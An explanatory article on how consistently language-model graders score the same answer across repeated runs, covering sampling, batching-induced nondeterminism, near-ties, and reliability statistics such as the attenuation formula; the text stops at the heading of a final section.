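# Self-consistency of language-model graders: why it matters for automated grading, how it is measured and how it is improved

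## Language models as graders, and what self-consistency means

A language model is a program that continues text. Since the early 2020s, people have used language models to mark essays, pick the better of two chatbot answers, and check summaries against their sources. The model receives the answer and instructions for judging it, then writes a grade. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Strictly speaking, a grader is the model together with its prompt (the instructions it receives) and its settings, so changing the prompt or settings makes a different grader.

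A language-model grader that grades the same answer twice may give it two different grades. Self-consistency is the degree to which a grader gives the same grade each time it grades the same input.

### What goes into a grading call

A grading call, or run, is one independent request to a grader about one item. The request contains the task, the answer and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria and indicates what each is worth. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the grader assigns points on exam questions using a rubric with defined criteria and levels. Some calls also include a reference answer. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, always gives the grader the task, then a reference solution, then the candidate's solution, without indicating who or what wrote it. The grader scores several dimensions of the answer for a total out of 100, which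 a fixed table converts to the 0–18 scale of German law exams. The pass mark is 4 points on that scale, or 50 out of 100.

Pointwise grading means scoring one answer by itself, as BenGER does. The scales vary. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote a widely copied prompt in which the grader considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, gives a short explanation, and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had models rate news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual accuracy, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each. The scoring tool in Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* returns a number between 0 and 1.

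In pairwise grading, the grader receives a question and two answers, and either picks the better answer or declares a tie. In pass/fail grading, it returns only a verdict, which sometimes combines several smaller verdicts. The graders in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) answer Yes or No to each item on a checklist, and an output passes only if every answer is Yes. A pass therefore becomes a fail if even one answer changes from Yes to No on a second run.

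The best format depends on what the grade is for. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise grading scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Six models make 15 pairs per question, and thirty make 435. Pointwise grading needs only one score per answer, and the scores convert easily into pairwise verdicts (the higher score wins), but they can miss small differences between two good answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise grading with collecting preferences, and pointwise grading with uses that need an absolute judgment, such as feedback to students. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, adds that ordinary pairwise ranking suits law exams poorly because examiners must give reasons and mark against fixed criteria. Candidates need to know whether their answers met the standard, which a ranking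 against other answers doesn't show.

### Where people use them

Universities are exploring AI marking to relieve pressure on staff, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026). In England, the exams regulator Ofqual restates in its working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* that using AI alone to set a student's mark does not comply with its rules.

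Most grading by language models probably doesn't involve student work. Developers use graders to score benchmarks, the standard test sets on which they compare models, when the answers are too open-ended for a program to check against a key. They also use graders in training. In the reinforcement fine-tuning that OpenAI documents, a second model grades the outputs of the model being trained, which then becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that get high grades. OpenAI is retiring this product, according to its *Graders* page, but the technique doesn't depend on it. *FairJudge* (2026) also describes graders as a practical tool for evaluating models and for training them on preferences.

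Language-model graders are also used to check systems already in use. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading of its editing agent to language-model graders. Its product team wrote the criteria, people periodically recalibrate the graders, and the company regularly runs one set of tests for quality and another to catch things that have stopped working. The guide generally recommends grading with ordinary code where possible, for example by running a program's tests. It describes language-model graders as flexible and able to handle open-ended work, but non-deterministic.

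### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score *z* by the temperature *T* before the conversion, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*).

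Suppose a grader is about to write a grade, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 50% for "7", 35% for "8" and 15% for "6". At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 63%, 31% and 6%. As the temperature falls further, the probability of "7" approaches 100%, and at zero the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities instead. Many graders write an explanation first, so there are usually dozens or hundreds of draws before the one that produces the grade. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, describe any single output as one draw from a probability distribution. Running a grader once therefore doesn't show which other grades it might have given.

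### MT-Bench

Several experiments on repeated grading use MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2023 to test whether language models could stand in for people in judging chatbots. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, math and coding. In one question, the chatbot must first write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

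Six models, ranging in strength from small open models such as LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered all 80 questions. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Each person covered at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. A researcher can give a grader the same pair of conversations repeatedly and compare its verdicts with one another and with the human votes.

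Many MT-Bench comparisons have too few human votes to measure agreement among people. Haldar and Hockenmaier started with 2,400 comparisons, each with zero to five human ratings, and kept the 761 that had at least two. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used only questions from MT-Bench and had other open models write new answers. MT-Bench remains in use, and *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) includes it among its pairwise test sets. But its original answers came from 2023 chatbots, some of them very weak, so a grader that is consistent on those pairs may not be consistent when comparing two strong answers from current models.

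### One essay, five runs

A grader might score the same essay five times and return 7, 8, 7, 6 and 8 out of ten. Each score comes from a new call with the same prompt and settings and no access to the other runs.

The average is 7.2. The five runs form ten pairs, of which two have identical grades and eight, including those two, are within a point. The essay passes in four of the five runs if the pass mark is 7, but in only two if it is 8. This variation may not matter to a teacher who wants a rough idea of how a draft is coming along, but it would matter to a student on the borderline.

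These numbers describe self-consistency, also known as intra-rater or test-retest reliability. Haldar and Hockenmaier call it self-reliability and define it as a judge's agreement with itself over multiple runs with the same prompt and settings. They note that researchers routinely report it for human raters in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnosis, but often omit it for language models.

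A self-consistent grader doesn't necessarily agree with other graders. If a second grader gives the same essay a 5 on all five runs, it is perfectly self-consistent but disagrees with the first grader every time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, treats a grader's agreement with itself, with other automated graders, and with people as separate questions. The answers are related, because two graders whose scores vary from run to run will rarely match exactly, but you can't infer one from another.

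Self-consistency also differs from robustness to changes in the input, because rewording the prompt or swapping the order of two answers gives the grader different text. The terms are easy to confuse, since Zheng and colleagues use "consistency" for the share of pairwise comparisons in which the same answer wins in both orders. A grader with pure position bias, which always prefers whichever answer comes first, is perfectly self-consistent because it always returns the same verdict on the same prompt, yet it prefers the other answer when the two are swapped. A swap test with one run in each order can also mislead, since conflicting verdicts may come from the order or from random variation between runs. Telling these apart takes several runs in each order.

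The name "self-consistency" causes the most confusion, because *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a method of getting better answers to reasoning problems. The method starts from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. It samples many solutions, 40 per question in the main experiments, instead of one greedy solution, then ignores the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. The idea is that a hard problem usually has several lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

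That procedure is self-consistency decoding. It combines a model's outputs and depends on variation between runs, whereas self-consistency in grading is a measured property that falls as grades vary more. The procedure can be applied to grading by taking a vote over repeated grades, since Wang and colleagues require only that the final answers come from a fixed set, such as a ten-point scale. However, the vote on the five grades above would be a tie between 7 and 8. It is also much less clear for an essay than for an arithmetic problem that good reasoning should converge on one right answer.

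### Reliability, validity and the question

"Reliability" is an even looser word in this literature. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found some researchers using it for agreement with human judgments and others for accuracy against known answers or similarity of meaning between outputs, and many using it with no definition at all. Measurement theory has a precise sense. Reliability is the share of the variance in grades that reflects stable differences between items and not measurement noise:

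reliability = variance of stable differences ÷ (variance of stable differences + variance of noise)

The five essay grades can supply the noise. Their variance is 0.7. Suppose every essay in a class fluctuates by that much from run to run, and that the essays' long-run average grades have a variance of 4, which means a typical spread of two points. The reliability of a single grade is then 4 ÷ 4.7, or about 0.85. Now take a class of near-equals, with long-run averages that typically differ by half a point, a variance of 0.25. The same grader, fluctuating exactly as before, has a reliability of 0.25 ÷ 0.95, about 0.26. So a grader has no reliability in the abstract, only a reliability on some set of items. (Fuller versions of the formula count other sources of noise too, such as the choice of grader.)

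Validity is the degree to which grades reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. Measurements can be reliable without being valid, as in a Stanford AIMS Lab chapter's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, an essay grader that rewards sheer length could rank the same essays in the same order every time, but for a bad reason. The lab still treats reliability as necessary for validity, reasoning that a result that changes at random with each measurement cannot be about the thing measured.

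This is the usual argument for caring about self-consistency, but it is harder to apply than it sounds, because a grader can become more consistent without its judgment becoming better informed. If the example grader's temperature is set to zero, its five runs may well all return 7. If 8 was nearly as probable as 7 before, it still is, but the software no longer draws it. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" and argue that a deterministic output is still a single sample and can mislead like any other. An exam board might still reasonably want that setting, so that two students who hand in the same words get the same mark.

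To be self-consistent enough to trust, a grader might have to return the same score on every run, or it might be enough for its average score over many runs to stabilize, even if individual scores vary. A grader that meets either standard may still be repeating the same mistake.

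## Why the same grader gives different grades to the same answer

A grader generates its explanation and grade one token at a time. For each token, the server running the model uses a long series of multiplications and additions to turn all the text so far into probabilities for the possible next tokens, then picks one based on those probabilities.

Two identical calls can diverge at two points in this loop. The server may draw a different token from the same probabilities, or slight differences in the arithmetic may change the probabilities themselves. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed (the starting number for the random number generator) makes the draws repeatable but does not affect the arithmetic.

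### Sampling and the written reasoning

Suppose that over many complete runs a grader gives a borderline essay a 7 in 50% of runs, an 8 in 35% and a 6 in 15%. Two runs agree if both return 7, both return 8 or both return 6, which has a probability of 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15², or about 0.40. So two runs disagree about 60% of the time. If the same grader gives a 7 to an essay that plainly deserves it in 94% of runs, an 8 in 3% and a 6 in 3%, two runs disagree only about 11% of the time.

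The grade usually comes after a written explanation, and much of the variation enters there. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so an early difference carries forward. Say the explanation of the borderline essay opens with a strength in half the runs and with a weakness in the other half. The overall percentages could then break down like this:

| Explanation opens with | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
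|---|---|---|---|
| a strength | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| a weakness | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| all runs | 15% | 50% | 35% |

With a pass mark of 8, the essay passes in more than half of the runs that open with praise and in fewer than one in six of the others. The model generates the grade as a continuation of what it has already written, which differs between the two groups of runs.

Explanations can also diverge without changing the grade. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four graders repeatedly check the output of two human-resources applications, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements, against lists of yes/no questions. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the justifications were much less stable. For questions that required counting, as few as 19% of runs gave the most common justification, and for subjective questions the figure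 ranged from 35% to 83%. This measure is strict, since it treats counts of 155 and 156 words as different reasoning even though both are under a 200-word limit and lead to the same verdict. When a yes/no question has a clear answer, the reasoning can vary a lot without changing the grade. Grades on a ten-point scale are probably more sensitive to such variation, because there are more boundaries that a small change of emphasis could cross.

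### Why the arithmetic varies at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but some graders can't be run at that setting. In their comparison of several graders, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature 1 because its vendor accepts no other value. Even at temperature zero, a grader can give different verdicts from run to run because of how computers add numbers.

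Computers store these numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of addition. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the correct answer of zero.

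That demonstration comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by Thinking Machines Lab of why the order of addition changes. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got exactly the same result every time. A GPU spreads its work over many cores, and in some programs each core can add its result to the total whenever it finishes, which makes the order unpredictable. Many engineers had blamed this, but the lab found that running a language model normally involves no such step. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs.

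To use its hardware efficiently, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. When the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to handle whole sums. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Other users' traffic can thus affect the last digits of the grader's scores, even though their text doesn't enter its prompt.

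Thinking Machines Lab then tested how much this affects written text by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They diverged further after that. When the lab switched to its own GPU routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

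### From a rounding error to a different grade

A change in the last digits usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable. It can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost equally probable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured this by running a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text alone and then in a batch of 32. Across 32,640 points where the model had to choose a token, the top choice changed at 62, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of points with the smallest gap between the top two scores. As a control, the study ran each text alone twice, and nothing changed.

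In a separate comparison of number formats on one GPU, the same test produced 320 changes in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. It produced 45 in another 16-bit format with more digits of precision and none in a 32-bit format. Coarser rounding makes the errors larger, so they can overturn larger gaps.

Even a rate of 0.19% per token matters, because an explanation contains many tokens and a single change can alter all the text after it. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a version of the model, fine-tuned on math problems, write complete solutions in bfloat16, 53.8% of 256 solutions differed somewhere between a batch of one and a batch of 32. These solutions averaged about 120 tokens. The model is tiny by current standards, so the exact rate may not carry over to commercial graders. The effect also depends on details that users are unlikely to check, such as text length.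 With texts of 384 tokens, batching altered more than half of the gaps at batch sizes of 8 and 16. With texts of 512 tokens, it had no effect on the scores at any batch size tested, so a developer who tested only the longer texts would miss the problem.

In the essay example, the model always takes the more probable opening at temperature zero. But if a strength and a weakness are almost equally probable openings, a rounding error can decide between them. The most probable grade is 8 after a strength and 7 after a weakness, so an error far too small to reflect any judgment about the essay can change the grade by a whole point.

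If longer explanations offer more chances to diverge, graders that write less should give the same grade more often when rerun. Yorke (2026) found this pattern with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. The grader compared two models' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and Yorke then reran it unchanged. When it reasoned before its verdict, the outcome (a win for one model, a win for the other, or a tie) changed on 17.7% to 21.2% of prompts, depending on the other instructions. When it returned only a label, the outcome changed on 2.0% to 7.0%. Length may not explain all of this difference. Under the benchmark's original criteria, the label-only version also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, and it called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the version that reasoned first.

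*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result. Its graders judged 400 pieces of code five times against fixed rubrics, with the model's reasoning effort set to medium and to none, and their grades were more repeatable with none. Neither experiment shows that less reasoning gives better grades. A grader that skips the reasoning may be more consistent only because it has fewer chances to reach a different grade.

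Rounding differences may also matter above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the token probabilities, which can affect a random draw as well as a greedy choice. For a grader at temperature 1, however, random sampling probably has a much larger effect than rounding.

### The same 100 requests, sent again

Most people who use a commercial grader can't see the batch size, the number format or the hardware, so they can only send the same request again and compare the results. Zhu and Zhang (2026) did this systematically in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and before starting they set minimum standards for how repeatable its judgments had to be. The grader never met those standards, so they studied the grader instead.

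Zhu and Zhang sent a model 100 requests, each to rank ten candidate solutions, and resent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. The rankings matched exactly in 78 cases, short of the required 99. The information returned with the responses gave no sign of a change.

An exact match is a strict test for a ranking of ten, which contains 45 pairwise orders. A single swap between neighbors fails it, and that was the only difference in 11 of the 22 changed rankings. The top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orders did not change. The grader was therefore fairly dependable for picking a winner but poor at reproducing a complete ranking.

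Zhu and Zhang first called the changes "overnight drift" because they assumed the company had altered something between the two days. To check, they sent the same 100 requests in five rounds a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds. The median share of rankings that matched exactly was 0.805 for two rounds on the same day and 0.800 for two rounds on different days. A repeat over five other days gave 0.815 for the same day and 0.810 for different days. Rankings varied about as much within a day as between days, so an unannounced change of model version isn't needed to explain the result.

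Changing providers didn't remove the problem either. With the same requests, the same-day medians were 0.88 for DeepSeek, 0.85 for OpenAI, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.74 for Mistral. These figures make it unlikely that the original result came from a fault at one company, but they don't show whose servers are more stable, because each provider ran a different model.

The pattern fits the batching account but doesn't prove it. Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, using routines designed to make batch size irrelevant. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was quiet and 10.75% of the time when eight other streams of requests were running. Load alone can therefore produce variation similar in size to that of the commercial services. The special routines should have prevented this, so either they didn't cover everything on that server or load also acts by some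 other route. Zhu and Zhang don't claim to know what causes the variation on the commercial services.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) hypothesizes that grades may also vary because of differences between generations of hardware and because of how "mixture-of-experts" models process tokens. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can depend on the other requests in the batch. An outside user has little chance of testing either hypothesis.

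### Near-ties

In an earlier experiment, Zhu and Zhang showed the model one candidate solution at a time and had it answer A or B to indicate whether the solution would turn out to be correct. Instead of using the letter, they ranked the four candidates for each problem by the probability that the model assigned to "correct". When they repeated the measurement, the probabilities were very stable, with a median change of only 0.0067, but the rankings were not stable. The median correlation between the original ranking and the repeat was 0.40, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

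The explanation is that the candidates had almost equal probabilities. Within a typical set of four, the two closest probabilities differed by about 0.0000000003, and the ordinary variation between measurements was more than 20 million times as large. In 12 of the 32 sets, at least two candidates had exactly the same probability. If two candidates score 0.9712000000 and 0.9712000003, and either score can move by 0.007 on the next run, their order is effectively random, even though 0.007 is a small error by most standards.

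Zhu and Zhang's task created these near-ties. About 78% of the candidate solutions were correct, and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect candidates. For the rest, all four candidates were right or all four were wrong, so there was no real difference to rank. The rankings were most stable when the model was given half of each solution, with a median correlation of 0.77. The median was zero when it was given only a quarter, because the candidates had hardly begun to differ. It was also zero when the model was given the full solutions, because these included the final answers and the model gave equally correct candidates nearly the same probability. This is a worst case, and Zhu and Zhang say that a grader comparing clearly different answers needn't behave this way.

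Ordinary grading has a milder version of the same problem, because it also turns a continuous preference into one of a few grades. If a grader leans almost equally toward giving an essay a 7 or an 8, a tiny shift in its preference changes the grade by a whole point, but the same shift wouldn't change a clear 7. Verdicts should therefore change mostly on close calls. In Yorke's reruns, the outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts where the grader had rated the two answers equal in a separate run, but on only about 5% of those where it had strongly preferred one.

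Several other measurements also show disagreement concentrated on a minority of items. Ayyagari ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature zero on 5,000 comparisons from an earlier version of Arena-Hard. Two runs disagreed on about 5% of comparisons on average, but 87.5% of comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), repeated verdicts on rubric criteria matched 94.9% of the time overall and 88.9% of the time on criteria classed as uncertain. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average, but more than 20% of the time on 28% of the questions. An average can therefore make a grader look slightly unreliable on every item when it is quite reliable on most and close to guessing on a few.

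Near-ties help explain which verdicts change, but not why some graders' verdicts change much more often than others'. Ayyagari gave four graders the same kinds of comparisons on one cloud platform, all at temperature zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, against 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 9.7% on another benchmark. Among comparisons whose verdict changed at least once, the rate of disagreement was between 34% and 40% for every grader, so the graders differed mainly in how many comparisons had verdicts that changed at all. That difference could come from the models or from how the platform runs them, and testing on a single platform can't show which.

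## How inconsistency limits the validity of a grade

Real graders change only some of their grades from run to run, so it is useful to calculate how much a given amount of inconsistency reduces validity. The calculation differs between labels, such as pass and fail, and numerical scores.

### Labels: at least half the disagreements

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers pass or fail, then marks them all again, and the two runs disagree on 100. If every answer has one right verdict, one of the two verdicts on each of those 100 answers is wrong. The 2,000 verdicts therefore include at least 100 errors, an error rate of at least 5%.

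If two runs disagree on a share *d* of items, at least one run is wrong on each of those items. Their error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ therefore satisfy *e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*, so the average error rate is at least *d*/2. A developer can find this minimum by rerunning the grader, without knowing the right verdicts.

More runs per item can establish a higher minimum error rate. A grader makes the fewest errors on an item when its most common verdict is right, and its errors are then the runs that give a different verdict. The share of such runs is called the flip rate, so the average error rate can't be lower than the average flip rate. On the borderline essay from the previous section, two runs disagree about 60% of the time, so *d*/2 gives a minimum error rate of 30%. The flip rate gives a minimum of 50%, because even if the most common grade, 7, is right, half the runs give a different grade.

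These minimums are substantial for some real graders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran each pairwise comparison 50 times and found an average flip rate of 13.6%. If each comparison had one right verdict, at least 13.6% of the verdicts were wrong. On the worst question, one grader departed from its most common verdict in 56% of runs, so at least 56% of its verdicts there were wrong, whichever verdict was right. Qwen3-32B, the most self-consistent grader that Haldar and Hockenmaier ran on MT-Bench, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. On each of the other 38.7%, at least one of the three verdicts was wrong, so its average error rate was at least 12.9%.

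The same reasoning gives no useful upper limit on the error rate. With pass/fail verdicts, exactly one run is wrong on each disagreement, so the average error rate is *d*/2 plus the share of items on which both runs return the same wrong verdict. In the first example, the runs agree on 900 answers and could be right or wrong on all of them, so the average error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If the runs never disagree, it could be from 0% to 100%. With three or more labels, both runs can be wrong even where they disagree, so the error rate can reach 100% at any level of consistency.

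A lower minimum error rate therefore doesn't mean a lower actual error rate. Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1 imply minimum error rates of 1% to 3.5% for the version that returned only a label and about 9% to 11% for the version that reasoned first. The label-only version could still be less accurate, because rerunning a grader doesn't reveal the mistakes it repeats.

### Scores: the attenuation formula

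Counting disagreements works less well for numerical scores, because it treats a one-point difference the same as a five-point one. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, instead treats each observed score as a stable part plus random noise. For a language-model grader, the stable part is the average score an answer would receive over very many runs. Psychologists call this average the "true score", but it needn't be correct. If a grader overrates long essays on every run, that bias is part of its true scores.

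Write the grader's scores as *X* = *T* + *E* and the human reference scores as *Y* = *U* + *F*, where *T* and *U* are the stable parts and *E* and *F* are noise that averages zero. Assume that the noise in each set of scores is unrelated to either stable part and to the noise in the other set. The relationship between the observed scores then follows in three steps:

1. The covariance of *X* and *Y* equals the covariance of *T* and *U*, because every term that involves noise is zero.
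2. The grader's reliability is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*, so the standard deviation of *X* is the standard deviation of *T* divided by the square root of the reliability. The same holds for *Y* and *U*.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Substituting from the first two steps gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(grader's reliability × reference's reliability)

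Noise in two sets of scores leaves their covariance unchanged but increases the spread of each, which weakens the correlation between them. The attenuation formula, from a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman, describes this effect.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a reliability of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini's scores on a ten-point scale. (The next section covers how researchers estimate reliability.) Suppose the human reference has a reliability of 0.80. The square root of 0.575 × 0.80 is about 0.68, so a single run of this grader can't be expected to correlate with the reference above 0.68, even if its long-run averages match the human ones perfectly. With a perfectly reliable human reference, the ceiling would rise only to 0.76. GPT-4.1-mini, the other grader in the study, has a reliability of 0.774, which gives it a ceiling of 0.79 against the 0.80 reference.

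The formula also helps diagnose a disappointing correlation. If GPT-4o-mini's scores correlate at 0.60 with that reference, dividing by 0.68 gives a true correlation of nearly 0.9, so most of the shortfall is noise, which averaging over several runs would reduce. A grader with a reliability of 0.99 and the same observed correlation has a true correlation of only about 0.67. Its scores differ from the human ones for reasons that persist from run to run, so rerunning it won't help.

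Noise in the human grades also lowers the highest agreement a grader can reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, simulated 1,000 essays on a 0–10 scale, each graded by two people whose errors had a standard deviation of two points. The simulation measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when the grades match exactly. A perfect grader reached 0.89 against the average of the two human grades. The two people reached 0.68 against each other, and a grader exactly as noisy as one person reached an estimated 0.75 against their average. A grader can therefore agree with the average more closely than the two people agree with each other without being any better than one of them, because the average contains less noise than either person's grades.

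Unreliable human ratings can put a very low ceiling on a grader's correlation with them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model graders with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. The estimated reliability of those averages was 0.093, which would limit even an error-free grader to a correlation of about 0.30. The reported interval for that estimate implies a ceiling between about 0.14 and 0.40. Averaging the ratings over broader families gave a reliability of 0.731 and a ceiling of about 0.85. The paper presents the 0.30 figure as dependent on assumptions, not as a limit on every comparison between graders and workers.

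The assumption most likely to fail is that the machine's errors are independent of the human rater's. Random token draws and rounding on a server are unrelated to a human rater's lapses, so independence is reasonable when people grade without seeing the machine's grade. If they see it first, some of the noise in the machine's grades can carry over into their own. If a person copied every machine grade, the correlation would be 1, regardless of the machine's reliability.

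A preference shared by the grader and the rater who supplied the reference can also push the observed correlation above the calculated ceiling. Researchers often estimate human reliability from the agreement between different raters, which treats one rater's personal tastes as noise. If the rater likes ornate prose and the grader rewards it too, the grader's stable scores correlate with what the estimate counted as noise.

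### What noise does at a pass mark

Suppose an answer averages 7.3 over many runs, the pass mark is 7, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.6, roughly the figure in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. The pass mark is then half a standard deviation below the answer's average. If the noise is normally distributed, the answer fails in about 31% of runs even though its average is a pass, and two runs give opposite results about 43% of the time.

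| Average score over many runs | Share of runs that fail a pass mark of 7 |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 50% |
| 7.3 | 31% |
| 7.6 | 16% |
| 7.9 | 7% |
| 8.2 | 2% |

The errors are symmetrical, so an essay that averages 6.7 passes in about 31% of runs. Such errors can occur even when the reliability coefficient is high. If the long-run averages in a class have a variance of 4, as in the first section's example, this grader has a reliability of about 0.92, but the student whose essay averages 7.3 has a 31% chance of failing.

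The 31% figure assumes that the grader can return fractions of a point. Many graders return only whole numbers, in which case a run fails the answer only if it returns a 6 or lower. If the grader always gives this answer a 6, 7 or 8, an average of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6 imply a 7 in 55% of runs, an 8 in 37.5% and a 6, which fails, in 7.5%. An exam board that wants to know how often borderline answers fail should therefore rerun the grader on them and count the failures, because the standard deviation alone doesn't determine the failure rate.

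Small errors can also add up when a pass depends on several verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. The answers were written so that the correct verdict on every point was known. On the 180 answers with usable output, the grader was wrong on 4.7% of individual points and, with a pass mark of six points, on 10% of pass/fail decisions. Zhu measured errors against known correct verdicts rather than differences between runs, but random changes in individual verdicts can add up in the same way.

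### A grader that always returns 7

Although inconsistency limits how valid a single grade can be, a consistent grade isn't necessarily valid. A grader that gives every essay a 7 produces identical grades on every run, but those grades contain no information about the essays.

A grader that gives every essay the same score always agrees with itself, but it doesn't have a high reliability coefficient. Reliability is the variance of stable differences between essays divided by the total variance, and here both are zero, so the ratio is undefined. If the grader gives an 8 instead of its usual score a random 2% of the time, whatever the essay, two runs still agree on about 96% of essays. The reliability is then zero, because none of the variance reflects differences between essays.

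A grader can therefore give identical outputs without having a high reliability coefficient. A milder version of the problem arises when a grader gives almost every answer an 8 or a 9. The answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for stable differences between them and probably helps explain the paper's low coefficients.

A high internal-consistency coefficient doesn't establish validity. A textbook exercise from Stanford AIMS Lab describes a test made of 1,000 copies of the same easy question. Answers to the copies would agree almost perfectly, so the test would have very high internal consistency, but it would measure almost nothing of interest.

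Zhu shows that a coefficient can mislead when people read it as a property of the grader. KR-20, a statistic for yes/no checklists, measures how strongly answers that satisfy one point on a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts, which a perfect grader would give. The middling score therefore mostly reflected how the answers had been built rather than the quality of the grading.

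In simulations, Zhu held the grader's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers barely differed to 0.68 when they differed widely. KR-20 was slightly higher for a grader that was wrong 20% of the time on a varied set of answers (0.457) than for one that was wrong 10% of the time on a less varied set (0.451).

Mistakes that follow a pattern can raise the coefficient. Claude Haiku 4.5's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised KR-20 to 0.522 from the 0.470 it would have averaged if they had been scattered at random. KR-20 needs only one run, so it doesn't measure self-consistency. But reliability across runs, which also depends on how varied the answers are, likewise counts any mistake the grader repeats as part of the stable score.

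*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a grader's reliability and validity don't limit each other. The argument is aimed at research on invariance, which tests whether a verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, so it doesn't directly address identical reruns. For reruns, *d*/2 and the attenuation formula do limit the accuracy of a single run, provided their assumptions hold, but not the accuracy of an average over many runs. A grader with a reliability of 0.1 could match the human reference perfectly when its grades are averaged over many runs, although a user who ran it once would be unlikely to notice.

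### When more than one grade is defensible

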